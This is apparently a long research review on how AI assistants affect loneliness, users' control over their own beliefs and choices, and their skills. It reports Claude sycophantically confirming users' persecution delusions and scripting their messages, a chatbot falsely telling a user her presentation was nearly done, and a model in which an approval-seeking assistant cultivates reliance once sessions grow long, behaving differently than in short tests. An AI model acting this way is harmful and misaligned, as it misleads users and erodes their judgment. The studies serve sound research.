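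The estimate is also imprecise. Together with the p-value, it implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3. If the true effect is 0.10, a study this precise would reach statistical significance less than six times in ten. When the odds are that low, the studies that do reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, because chance has often enlarged their estimates.

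Two weeks after participants were free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness remained (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). It looks larger than at the end of the break, but the margins of error overlap so much that it may not have grown. The two-week group also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous than the control group (β = 0.18 for both), although neither difference had been significant when the break ended. The autonomy result is relevant to disempowerment because it suggests that people felt more in charge of their own choices, but it was only just significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

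The effect may have lasted because participants used AI less after the break than before it. They reported using it less, and the difference from the control group was large (β = −0.43 for time spent). But ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference between the groups. The records cover fewer people and only one assistant, so they may have missed a real change. Participants may also have exaggerated how much their habits had changed, which would be a reason to treat their answers about loneliness with more caution.

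### Asking people instead of AI

Zhao and colleagues suspect that AI assistants replace practical requests for help that give two people a reason to talk. In written answers, some participants said they had asked family members for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues during the break. Others said they had been less distracted or more present in conversations. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows*, about 42% of the answers described little or no change in social interaction.

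In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found signs that changes in people's social lives could explain the fall in loneliness. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because they randomised the break from AI but not the socialising. People who feel less lonely for some other reason may go out more.

Another pattern in the data gives some support to the idea that AI use removes occasions for contact, rather than hours available for it. The effect of stopping on loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not vary with how much time people said they spent on AI each day. If hours spent on ChatGPT crowded out company, the heaviest users should have benefited most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of more routines over time, so stopping changes more of them. But people are poor judges of how long they spend online,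 and early adopters of ChatGPT may differ from later ones in other ways.

The break also removed every use of AI at once. About four-fifths of participants had used AI for social purposes at least once, so some of the effect could come from giving up occasional personal conversations. Such conversations were a low share of chats, so they are unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the experiment does not rule that out.

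Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, tested help-seeking more directly. They asked 248 office and other knowledge workers to read about ten short scenarios each, in which they did a task with or without AI. After each scenario, participants rated how far they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. On a five-point scale, ratings averaged 0.24 points lower when the scenario included AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points) and also significant for proofreading (0.26). For looking up facts, it was small and could have arisen by chance, perhaps because people were already reluctant to bother a colleague with such questions.

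Participants were more willing to ask a colleague when the scenario had them using AI in a shared workspace that colleagues could see. The gap between shared and private use was 0.31 points, slightly more than the average gap between using AI and not using it. An employer could therefore protect some of this contact without taking AI away, if people behave as they say they would. That is a large assumption, because the situations were imagined and participants who read scenarios both with and without AI may have guessed what the researchers expected.

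Fewer requests for help are not always a loss. Someone who gets a good answer from AI has less need to ask a coworker, and Chow and colleagues point out that using AI for routine questions can spare coworkers unnecessary interruptions. Zhao's team surveyed the people who gave up AI, but not the relatives and coworkers they turned to, some of whom may have preferred not to be asked.

### Does AI free up time for other people?

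The main rival hypothesis predicts the opposite result, that people should have less time for company without AI. On this view, AI assistants save time on chores and work, and people could spend that time with friends and family.

Zhao's data do not fit that prediction. Participants who gave up AI for two weeks socialised more, and their working hours did not differ significantly from the control group's. AI may still have been saving them time, since without it they may have produced less, or worse work, in the same hours. The study did not measure their output. Because the trial captures only the net effect on socialising, AI could also have been freeing some time for seeing people while displacing more contact than it made possible.

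The recipe example shows why saved time may not make up for lost contact. Suppose a call to your mother about a recipe takes 20 minutes and ChatGPT answers in one. You would have spent the 19 minutes you save talking to her. To have about as much contact as before, you would have to spend that time with someone, and the evidence suggests that people often don't.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) offers the best evidence that AI frees time at home. The researchers studied browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. To address self-selection, they predicted who would adopt ChatGPT from browsing before its release, because households that had spent more of their time on websites whose functions a chatbot can replace were more likely to adopt it later. Using only this predicted part of adoption,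 they estimated that ChatGPT raised the time spent on leisure websites to about four and a half times its previous level, with no change in the time spent on productive tasks such as education and job searches. They interpret this as people becoming more efficient at those tasks and using the time saved for leisure.

Taken at face value, though, the figures mean that total browsing rose. The extra hours must have come from activities the data do not cover, such as using a phone, watching television or seeing other people. The study therefore supports the claim that AI makes household tasks more efficient, but gives no sign that people spend the saved time together.

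Evidence from workplaces is mixed. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found in a survey of Korean workers that generative AI cut working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers spent most of the saved time on leisure at work, which could mean chatting with colleagues or looking at a phone. But Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school describes an eight-month study of a 200-person technology company in which AI did not free up time. Employees took on more kinds of task and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

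In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in diaries from the American Time Use Survey, in which people record what they did the previous day. They compared occupations by how much generative AI could help with their tasks. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this measure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week in 2023 than in 2022. In diaries going back to 2004, workers in jobs more exposed to AI in general cut back on relaxing, socialising and travelling, while their screen time barely changed.

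These results count against the time-saving hypothesis, but the estimate for 2023 is surprisingly large for ChatGPT's first full year. Jiang and colleagues cite a survey in which only 33% of respondents' organisations had adopted generative AI by then. The researchers measured what AI could do in each occupation, not whether the diarists used it, so something else that affected office jobs in 2023 may explain part of the change. Workers in more exposed occupations also spent more time on civic activities, which does not fit a simple story of withdrawal.

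### How far to trust the result

As in the French trial, Zhao's participants knew which group they were in and reported their own outcomes, so those who spent two weeks without ChatGPT may have reported being more sociable because they expected to be. It is mildly reassuring that they reported no clear improvement in mood or general well-being, because people who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported those benefits too.

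Uneven drop-out is a more serious problem. About 14% of the two-week group did not complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the control group, perhaps because the bonus for abstaining was $80 in the two-week group and only $5.71 in the control group. Random assignment cannot keep the groups alike if different kinds of people drop out of each. For example, control participants whose social lives picked up during those weeks may have stopped answering surveys, which would make the control group seem lonelier than it really was. The researchers adjusted for the missing people, but such adjustments work only if the data collected can account for who left.

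The p-value of 0.03 is close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold that small choices in the analysis matter. The team had planned to compare loneliness before and after the break, but their main analysis also used all the surveys in between. They disclosed the change, and a version closer to the original plan gave estimates of similar size and direction. Loneliness was also one of four main outcomes. If the break had no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 19%. The follow-up result remained significant after a correction for testing several outcomes, with an adjusted p-value of 0.047.

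Participants had to accept $40 a week to go without AI assistants, which excluded the people who value them most. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, found that in March 2026 the median American adult would have given up AI chatbots for a month for $11.40. The mean was $124.50 because a minority wanted far more, and Zhao's result may not apply to them.

Two weeks is also a short time to go without a tool that was part of people's routine. Over a longer period, the novelty of asking others for help might have worn off, or people might have found other substitutes, such as a search engine. The friends and colleagues of those who abstained still had AI, so they could answer participants' questions but had no new reason to ask any. If a whole office gave up AI, its members might talk to each other more than Zhao's participants did, or they might be too busy to help.

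Asking another person for help may not lead to much conversation if that person can use AI. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), an interview study of students, found that classmates often responded to requests for help by passing on AI output or telling the person to ask AI. Students who avoided AI therefore also lost some peer support.

No other team has yet repeated the experiment. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) asked 11 South Korean knowledge workers to give up chatbots for four days and record in a diary when they wanted to use one. With so few participants and no comparison group, that study cannot measure an effect on loneliness. The closest thing to independent support comes from the French trial, which added AI use instead of removing it. Osmonbekov reports that participants who had daily personal conversations with AI spent less time in person with friends and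 family. The two results are consistent, but the French trial concerned personal conversations, so the evidence that using AI for recipes and brainstorming has the same effect still comes mainly from Zhao's study.

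## Signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

The questionnaires in Zhao's trial recorded whether people felt in charge of their own choices, but could not show whether they had been giving up those choices. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), two researchers at Anthropic and two from outside the company used language models to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of this. They looked for cases in which a user might come to believe something false, adopt a judgment that was not really their own, or act against their values.

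### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues consider a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions are misaligned with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the site is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It might instead pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment, even though they don't believe that. Or the person might understand the forest's importance and want to protect it but, short of time, submit an assistant-drafted public comment that doesn't express their view.

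The researchers define values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. Whether someone is disempowered therefore depends on their own values, so two people could submit the same comment after the same conversation and only one of them might be disempowered.

Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on that judgment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still gets where they want to go. Deference can also be reasonable, as when children defer to their parents. It becomes disempowering when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that conflict with the person's values.

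Disempowerment is hard to measure because a transcript rarely shows what a user values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for it. They give the example of a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and shapes what patients believe about their own health. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor uses that position in the patient's interest. The researchers called disempowerment "actualised" only when the conversation contained signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.

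Because the ratings measure the potential for disempowerment, they still count deference. A user who asks Claude for a moral verdict on everything gets a severe rating, even if they would have reached the same verdicts after careful thought. The ratings for distorted beliefs are less open to this objection because they depend mainly on whether Claude confirmed or invented something false.

### How language models rated the conversations

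The sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, no researcher read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intent. That left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions. It also described what the user and Claude had done. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group.

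Opus also rated four "amplifying factors", which the researchers expected to make disempowerment more likely:

- Authority projection is treating the AI as a superior judge. Some users called Claude a mentor, and a few addressed it as "Master".
- Attachment is a strong emotional bond with the AI, for example as a romantic partner.
- Dependency is needing the AI to get through the day. In one severe pattern, users asked whether they should shower or eat first.
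- Vulnerability covers crises, isolation and major upheavals in a user's life.

The more severe these factors were, the more often Opus also found potential for disempowerment. Part of this association comes from the method, because the same model rated both from the same text and the categories overlap. For example, a user who trusts only Claude's ethical guidance fits the description of severe value judgment distortion and also looks like someone projecting authority onto Claude.

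To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The researchers also tested the small model on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. It discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential.

These checks are too small to show how often something rare happens. Opus found about 1,140 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs, which is 1% of those it rated. If it wrongly gave a severe rating to one conversation in 200, almost half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check of 50 conversations could easily miss an error rate that low. Opus may also have missed real cases, particularly if it shares the blind spots of the Claude models whose replies it was judging.

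### How often it happened

The table combines rates from the paper with figures from a summary that Anthropic published alongside it.

| Potential for | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
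| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Reality distortion was the most common type of severe disempowerment potential, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. Severe vulnerability, an amplifying factor, appeared in about 0.3%, and severe cases of the other amplifying factors were much rarer.

Opus detected signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of actualised action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). It detected no actualised value judgment distortion. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. But they had only a handful of known cases to check the ratings against, so the figures could be wrong in either direction.

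The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on health and wellness and under 1% on software development. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk for someone asking whether to leave their husband.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. This assumes that the chatbot behaves like Claude and attracts similar users. The 76,000 are conversations, so the number of people would be smaller if some users return every day with the same delusion.

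### What the conversations looked like

When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it was usually by agreeing with them and rarely by making things up. Users brought a suspicion, Claude endorsed it with words like "CONFIRMED", and they built on it. In one severe pattern, users took technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Some users ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of those who acted on such beliefs expressed no regret in the conversation.

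Action distortion mostly involved scripts. Users asked what to say to someone they were attracted to, and Claude supplied the exact words, emojis and timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users sent each message with few or no changes and came back to ask for the next one, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges.

In about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and that they should have listened to their intuition. Regret alone is weak evidence of disempowerment, since people also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially after a rejection. The feeling that the words belonged to someone else is closer to what the researchers mean by the term.

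*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides separate evidence on false beliefs by analysing chat logs from people who said chatbots had harmed them. Every participant had talked to a chatbot that expressed romantic love or close friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Because the study recruited people who reported harm, it cannot show how common delusional spirals are.

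*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that even rational people are at risk. The model describes an ideal Bayesian, someone who always updates their beliefs correctly by the rules of probability. Suppose, for example, that a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her colleagues are plotting against her. She assumes that a chatbot is three times as likely to agree with her if the plot is real, but it always agrees. Each time she mentions a new coincidence and the chatbot agrees, she triples the odds. They start at 1 to 9 and reach 27 to 1 after five rounds, so she is 96% sure. Her calculations are correct, but they rely on a false assumption about the chatbot.

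### User ratings and training

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held for all three kinds of distortion. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs also gave unusually favourable ratings. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, but this is partly true by definition, because regret was one of the signs Opus looked for.

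Most users never rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. The data also cannot show whether the same person would have preferred a reply that left more of the decision to them. Cheng's randomised experiment, in which people rated sycophantic replies more highly, is better evidence of this.

Training Claude directly on such ratings might make it more disempowering. In practice, developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest neither increased nor reduced disempowerment much, so the model did not reproduce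 the tendency in the users' ratings or correct for it.

A company can also target the problem directly. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In about 6%, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy is narrower than disempowerment, but this study also found that relationships were a problem area. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% against 9%), so Anthropic trained its next models on artificial examples of such pushback. In a difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Other parts of the training had also changed, so the new examples may not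 explain all of the improvement.

Anthropic also recommends teaching users to notice when they are handing over their judgment to AI. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches the goals of an AI literacy course to Sharma's categories. But its author matched them after reading the study, and knows of no direct evidence that understanding how AI works makes people less likely to treat it as a person.

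### Why the rate rose in 2025

Sharma and colleagues could also look further back using the rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it.

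Part of the rise may come from changes in what people rate. Imagine 100 rated conversations, of which four are disempowering and 50 are complaints about failed tasks. If the next version of Claude fails less often and the complaints drop to ten, the same four disempowering conversations make up almost 7% of the remaining 60, up from 4%. Sharma and colleagues found that the rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so the rise isn't simply a shift towards those topics, but people may still have changed which conversations they rate within each topic.

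Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to more flattering models. The company cannot say which explanation is right, and it is hard to predict from the data whether the rate will keep rising.

### Are people giving up control or using it?

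Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply like to defer. Someone who finds it hard to write a tactful message may reasonably prefer to send a good one that Claude drafted. The study also did not compare Claude with other sources of advice. People have always asked friends whether they were in the right, and friends often take their side.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more favourable picture. The Stanford researchers used the same kind of automated ratings to analyse 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked largely on its own in 18%. In conversations seeking personal medical guidance, the AI worked largely on its own only 4.9% of the time. Users most often reworked Claude's output substantially, and the share who used it unchanged fell from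 21% for trivial tasks to 13% for those with the highest stakes.

These results mostly describe something different from what Sharma's team measured. A man who tells Claude to write a break-up message and keeps asking for changes is leading the conversation, but he may still send something he does not mean. More worryingly, Shao and colleagues also found that in conversations with the highest stakes, users criticised and reworked the output less than in some less important tasks, and more often simply asked Claude to explain it. They may have been checking the answer carefully, or felt unable to challenge it.

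The Stanford team designed its own questions and was free to publish unwelcome findings, but Anthropic ran the analysis and the researchers saw only grouped results. Anthropic warns in its account of the project that the ratings are sensitive to question wording, and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Shao and colleagues refined each question using ten conversations from a public dataset until the model agreed with them on all ten. Because they tested the question on the same ten conversations, the perfect agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. The concern about wording also applies to Sharma's study, although that team checked its ratings on a separate set of conversations.

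Interviews can show what transcripts leave out. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Google and a consultancy studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries and interviews at home or at work. Participants most often said that AI had made them more capable of shaping their own lives.

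One participant, whom the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her it was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had done far more for her overall, including helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Another participant, Angela, credited a chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired.

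One of the severe patterns involved Claude calling a user's partner abusive and telling the user to leave. That can be reckless when based on one side of a story, or it can be what someone in an abusive relationship needs to hear. Sharma's method might have flagged both kinds of conversation, and Opus had no way to find out what the partner was really like. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) raises the related problem that most research on whether people rely too much on AI uses tasks with a correct answer, which many personal questions do not have.

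The interviews also cannot show that participants were right about what AI had done for them. If a chatbot had confirmed someone's false suspicions, they too might say it had given them clarity. Beacock and colleagues recognise that some of the gains may be illusory or temporary, and several participants shared this worry. One noticed that he wanted to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was getting dumb. The sample was small and consisted mostly of keen users. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the research.

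People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains, and they tended to use AI for more personal matters. Some of them resemble the users Sharma's team classed as vulnerable, so the people who feel they benefit most may also be among those at greatest risk. Participants with little confidence in their own judgment were more likely to defer to AI. One of them, Lila, kept asking ChatGPT to revise her work emails and then berated herself for wasting time.

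Randomised trials avoid some of these problems, but the one by Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether people acted against their values. Researchers could test that by asking people what they want from a difficult conversation, randomly giving some an AI assistant to help them prepare, and asking a month later whether they stood by what they had said.

### How reliance could grow over many conversations

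Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether users relied on Claude more over time. They suggest that inauthentic choices may compound, because each choice shapes the situations in which a person makes the next. They also suggest that gradual disempowerment could occur if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well.

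Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical model of growing reliance. One of his examples is a driver who starts asking an AI assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can no longer work out the route alone. Let ε be the share of the driver's decisions that follow the advice. After each round it becomes

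new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the assistant's messages encourage reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose η is 0.1, δ is 0.02 and the driver starts out fully independent. After ten rounds, the driver follows the advice 60% of the time, and the share eventually levels off at 83%. If the assistant then stopped encouraging reliance, it would take about 34 rounds for the share to halve.

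Oberman then works out what an assistant should do if its only aim is to win the user's approval in each round. The benefit of encouraging reliance comes later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In his worked example, the best strategy is to just answer questions when a session lasts 15 rounds, but to cultivate reliance when it lasts 16. The threshold depends on the numbers he chose. An assistant that behaves well in short tests could therefore behave differently once a company lets it remember users for months, even if its reward stays the same.

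Two of the safeguards he considers would help. Limiting how much the assistant can influence the user would cap the loss of control, and clearing its memory often enough would remove the incentive to encourage reliance. Neither would undo the effects of decisions the assistant had already steered.

Oberman also defines power more strictly than Sharma and colleagues do. He measures it by what a person could still secure for themselves even if the assistant worked against them. By that standard, a driver who always follows good directions has lost power, because the directions could become bad. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, the driver is not disempowered as long as they understand their situation and go where they want. Many people would accept the loss of power Oberman describes in exchange for reliable directions, and they already accept something similar when they trust a doctor.

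The model assumes an assistant that plans ahead to maximise approval and a person whose goals never change, so it is not evidence that current assistants cultivate reliance on purpose. It also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who is told to make an odd turn, infers there is traffic ahead and chooses a different route. If people treat advice the way Shao's users treated most of Claude's output, that omission could make the model too pessimistic.

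## Skills and effort when AI does the work

Researchers have begun to test whether real people lose skills to AI as Oberman's driver did, mostly by studying students, programmers and doctors. Many start from the idea of cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do mental work one would otherwise do oneself. Offloading is old and often sensible, as when someone writes a shopping list instead of memorizing it.

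Offloading work to AI could leave people less capable in three ways. A learner may never acquire a skill, an expert may lose one through lack of practice, and someone who keeps a skill may make less effort while AI is available. The evidence is strongest for learners. Studies of experts have conflicting results, and it is unclear whether people continue to make less effort when they no longer have AI.

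### Learners who get the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised it, and they then sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their textbooks and notes, with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a guided version that gave hints instead of answers.

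The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the guided one by 127%. On the exam, however, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used textbooks. Students with the guided chatbot did about as well as the textbook group, so their higher practice scores did not reflect extra learning.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that most students with the ordinary chatbot asked it for answers, and these were correct only 51% of the time. The researchers had given the guided chatbot correct solutions, so the two differed in accuracy as well as in how they helped. Some of the harm may have come from copying wrong answers, which current models would rarely give in school mathematics. Students with the ordinary chatbot also believed they had learned as much as everyone else, so they may not have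 noticed the harm to their learning.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect among adults. The researchers paid 52 people who regularly programmed in Python to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, and the AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

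The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
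|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

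The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, as high as the group without AI. This is encouraging, but the group was tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Participants also had little reason to learn, since they received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could.

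The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it. He argues that they could still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. Suppose a programmer learns r times as much per task with AI and completes k times as many tasks. They learn more in total if

r × k > 1.

In Goedecke's example, r is 0.75, so the programmer would have to complete over a third more tasks. The AI users in the trial finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which is not nearly enough. Goedecke replies that half of them spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand, and that the others were 25% faster than the group without AI. Newer tools that write code directly into a project could raise k much more. But Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less per task with such tools, because users no longer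 have to think about what to ask.

AI can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. The ChatGPT group had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for the group without help. Its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints.

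The guided chatbot in Turkey produced no such gain, but it was tested against a stronger alternative. The students without a chatbot had just heard a lecture on the topic and had their notes in front of them. A chatbot may therefore help most when a learner would otherwise be stuck. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor barred from giving answers helped disadvantaged students manage their own studying, which suggests that the design matters as much as the model.

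### Experts who work with AI

Losing a skill is different from failing to learn one, because an expert has years of practice to build on. The main evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

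*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 that the same doctors performed without AI in the three months after. The share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change, but they were rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

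At the same time, the centres began performing almost twice as many colonoscopies, because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022 and they took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for differences in patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent examining each bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because doctors find less when they hurry.

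The colonoscopies that the doctors performed with AI in the later period add to the doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that doctors achieved before they had any AI, although this difference was not statistically significant. AI may have only partly made up for lost skill, but a change in the patients or the workload would also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

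Two other studies found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least five millimetres, which are quicker to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory test.

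| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone than before it arrived. But the less experienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary improvement over about a year and a half could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors had found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case removing it would have had little effect on their performance.

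Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for three years at a centre with AI in half its examination rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). Across 4,712 colonoscopies, the detection rate in rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI system.

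Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. That could explain why the two studies' results differ, but the doctors in Okumura's study also switched between working with and without AI, and their unaided performance did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The case that experienced doctors lose skill therefore depends on one study, whose result has another plausible explanation.

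### Making less effort

People may also keep a skill but use it less while AI is present. In the best-known study of this, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes as people wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed the lowest neural engagement, according to Zhou's summary.

Brain activity during a task partly reflects how much of the task someone is doing, so this finding does not prove that AI makes people less intelligent, although some readers took it as proof. A person using a calculator would probably show less activity than someone doing long division, but could still know how to divide. To show a loss of ability, researchers have to take the tool away and see how people perform. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) also lists the study among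 those limited by small samples, in which a few unusual participants can change the result.

Liu and colleagues ran three larger trials, with 1,222 people in total, to test whether people try less hard once AI is taken away. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that had the correct answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

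People who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only six of the 191 with AI, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members.

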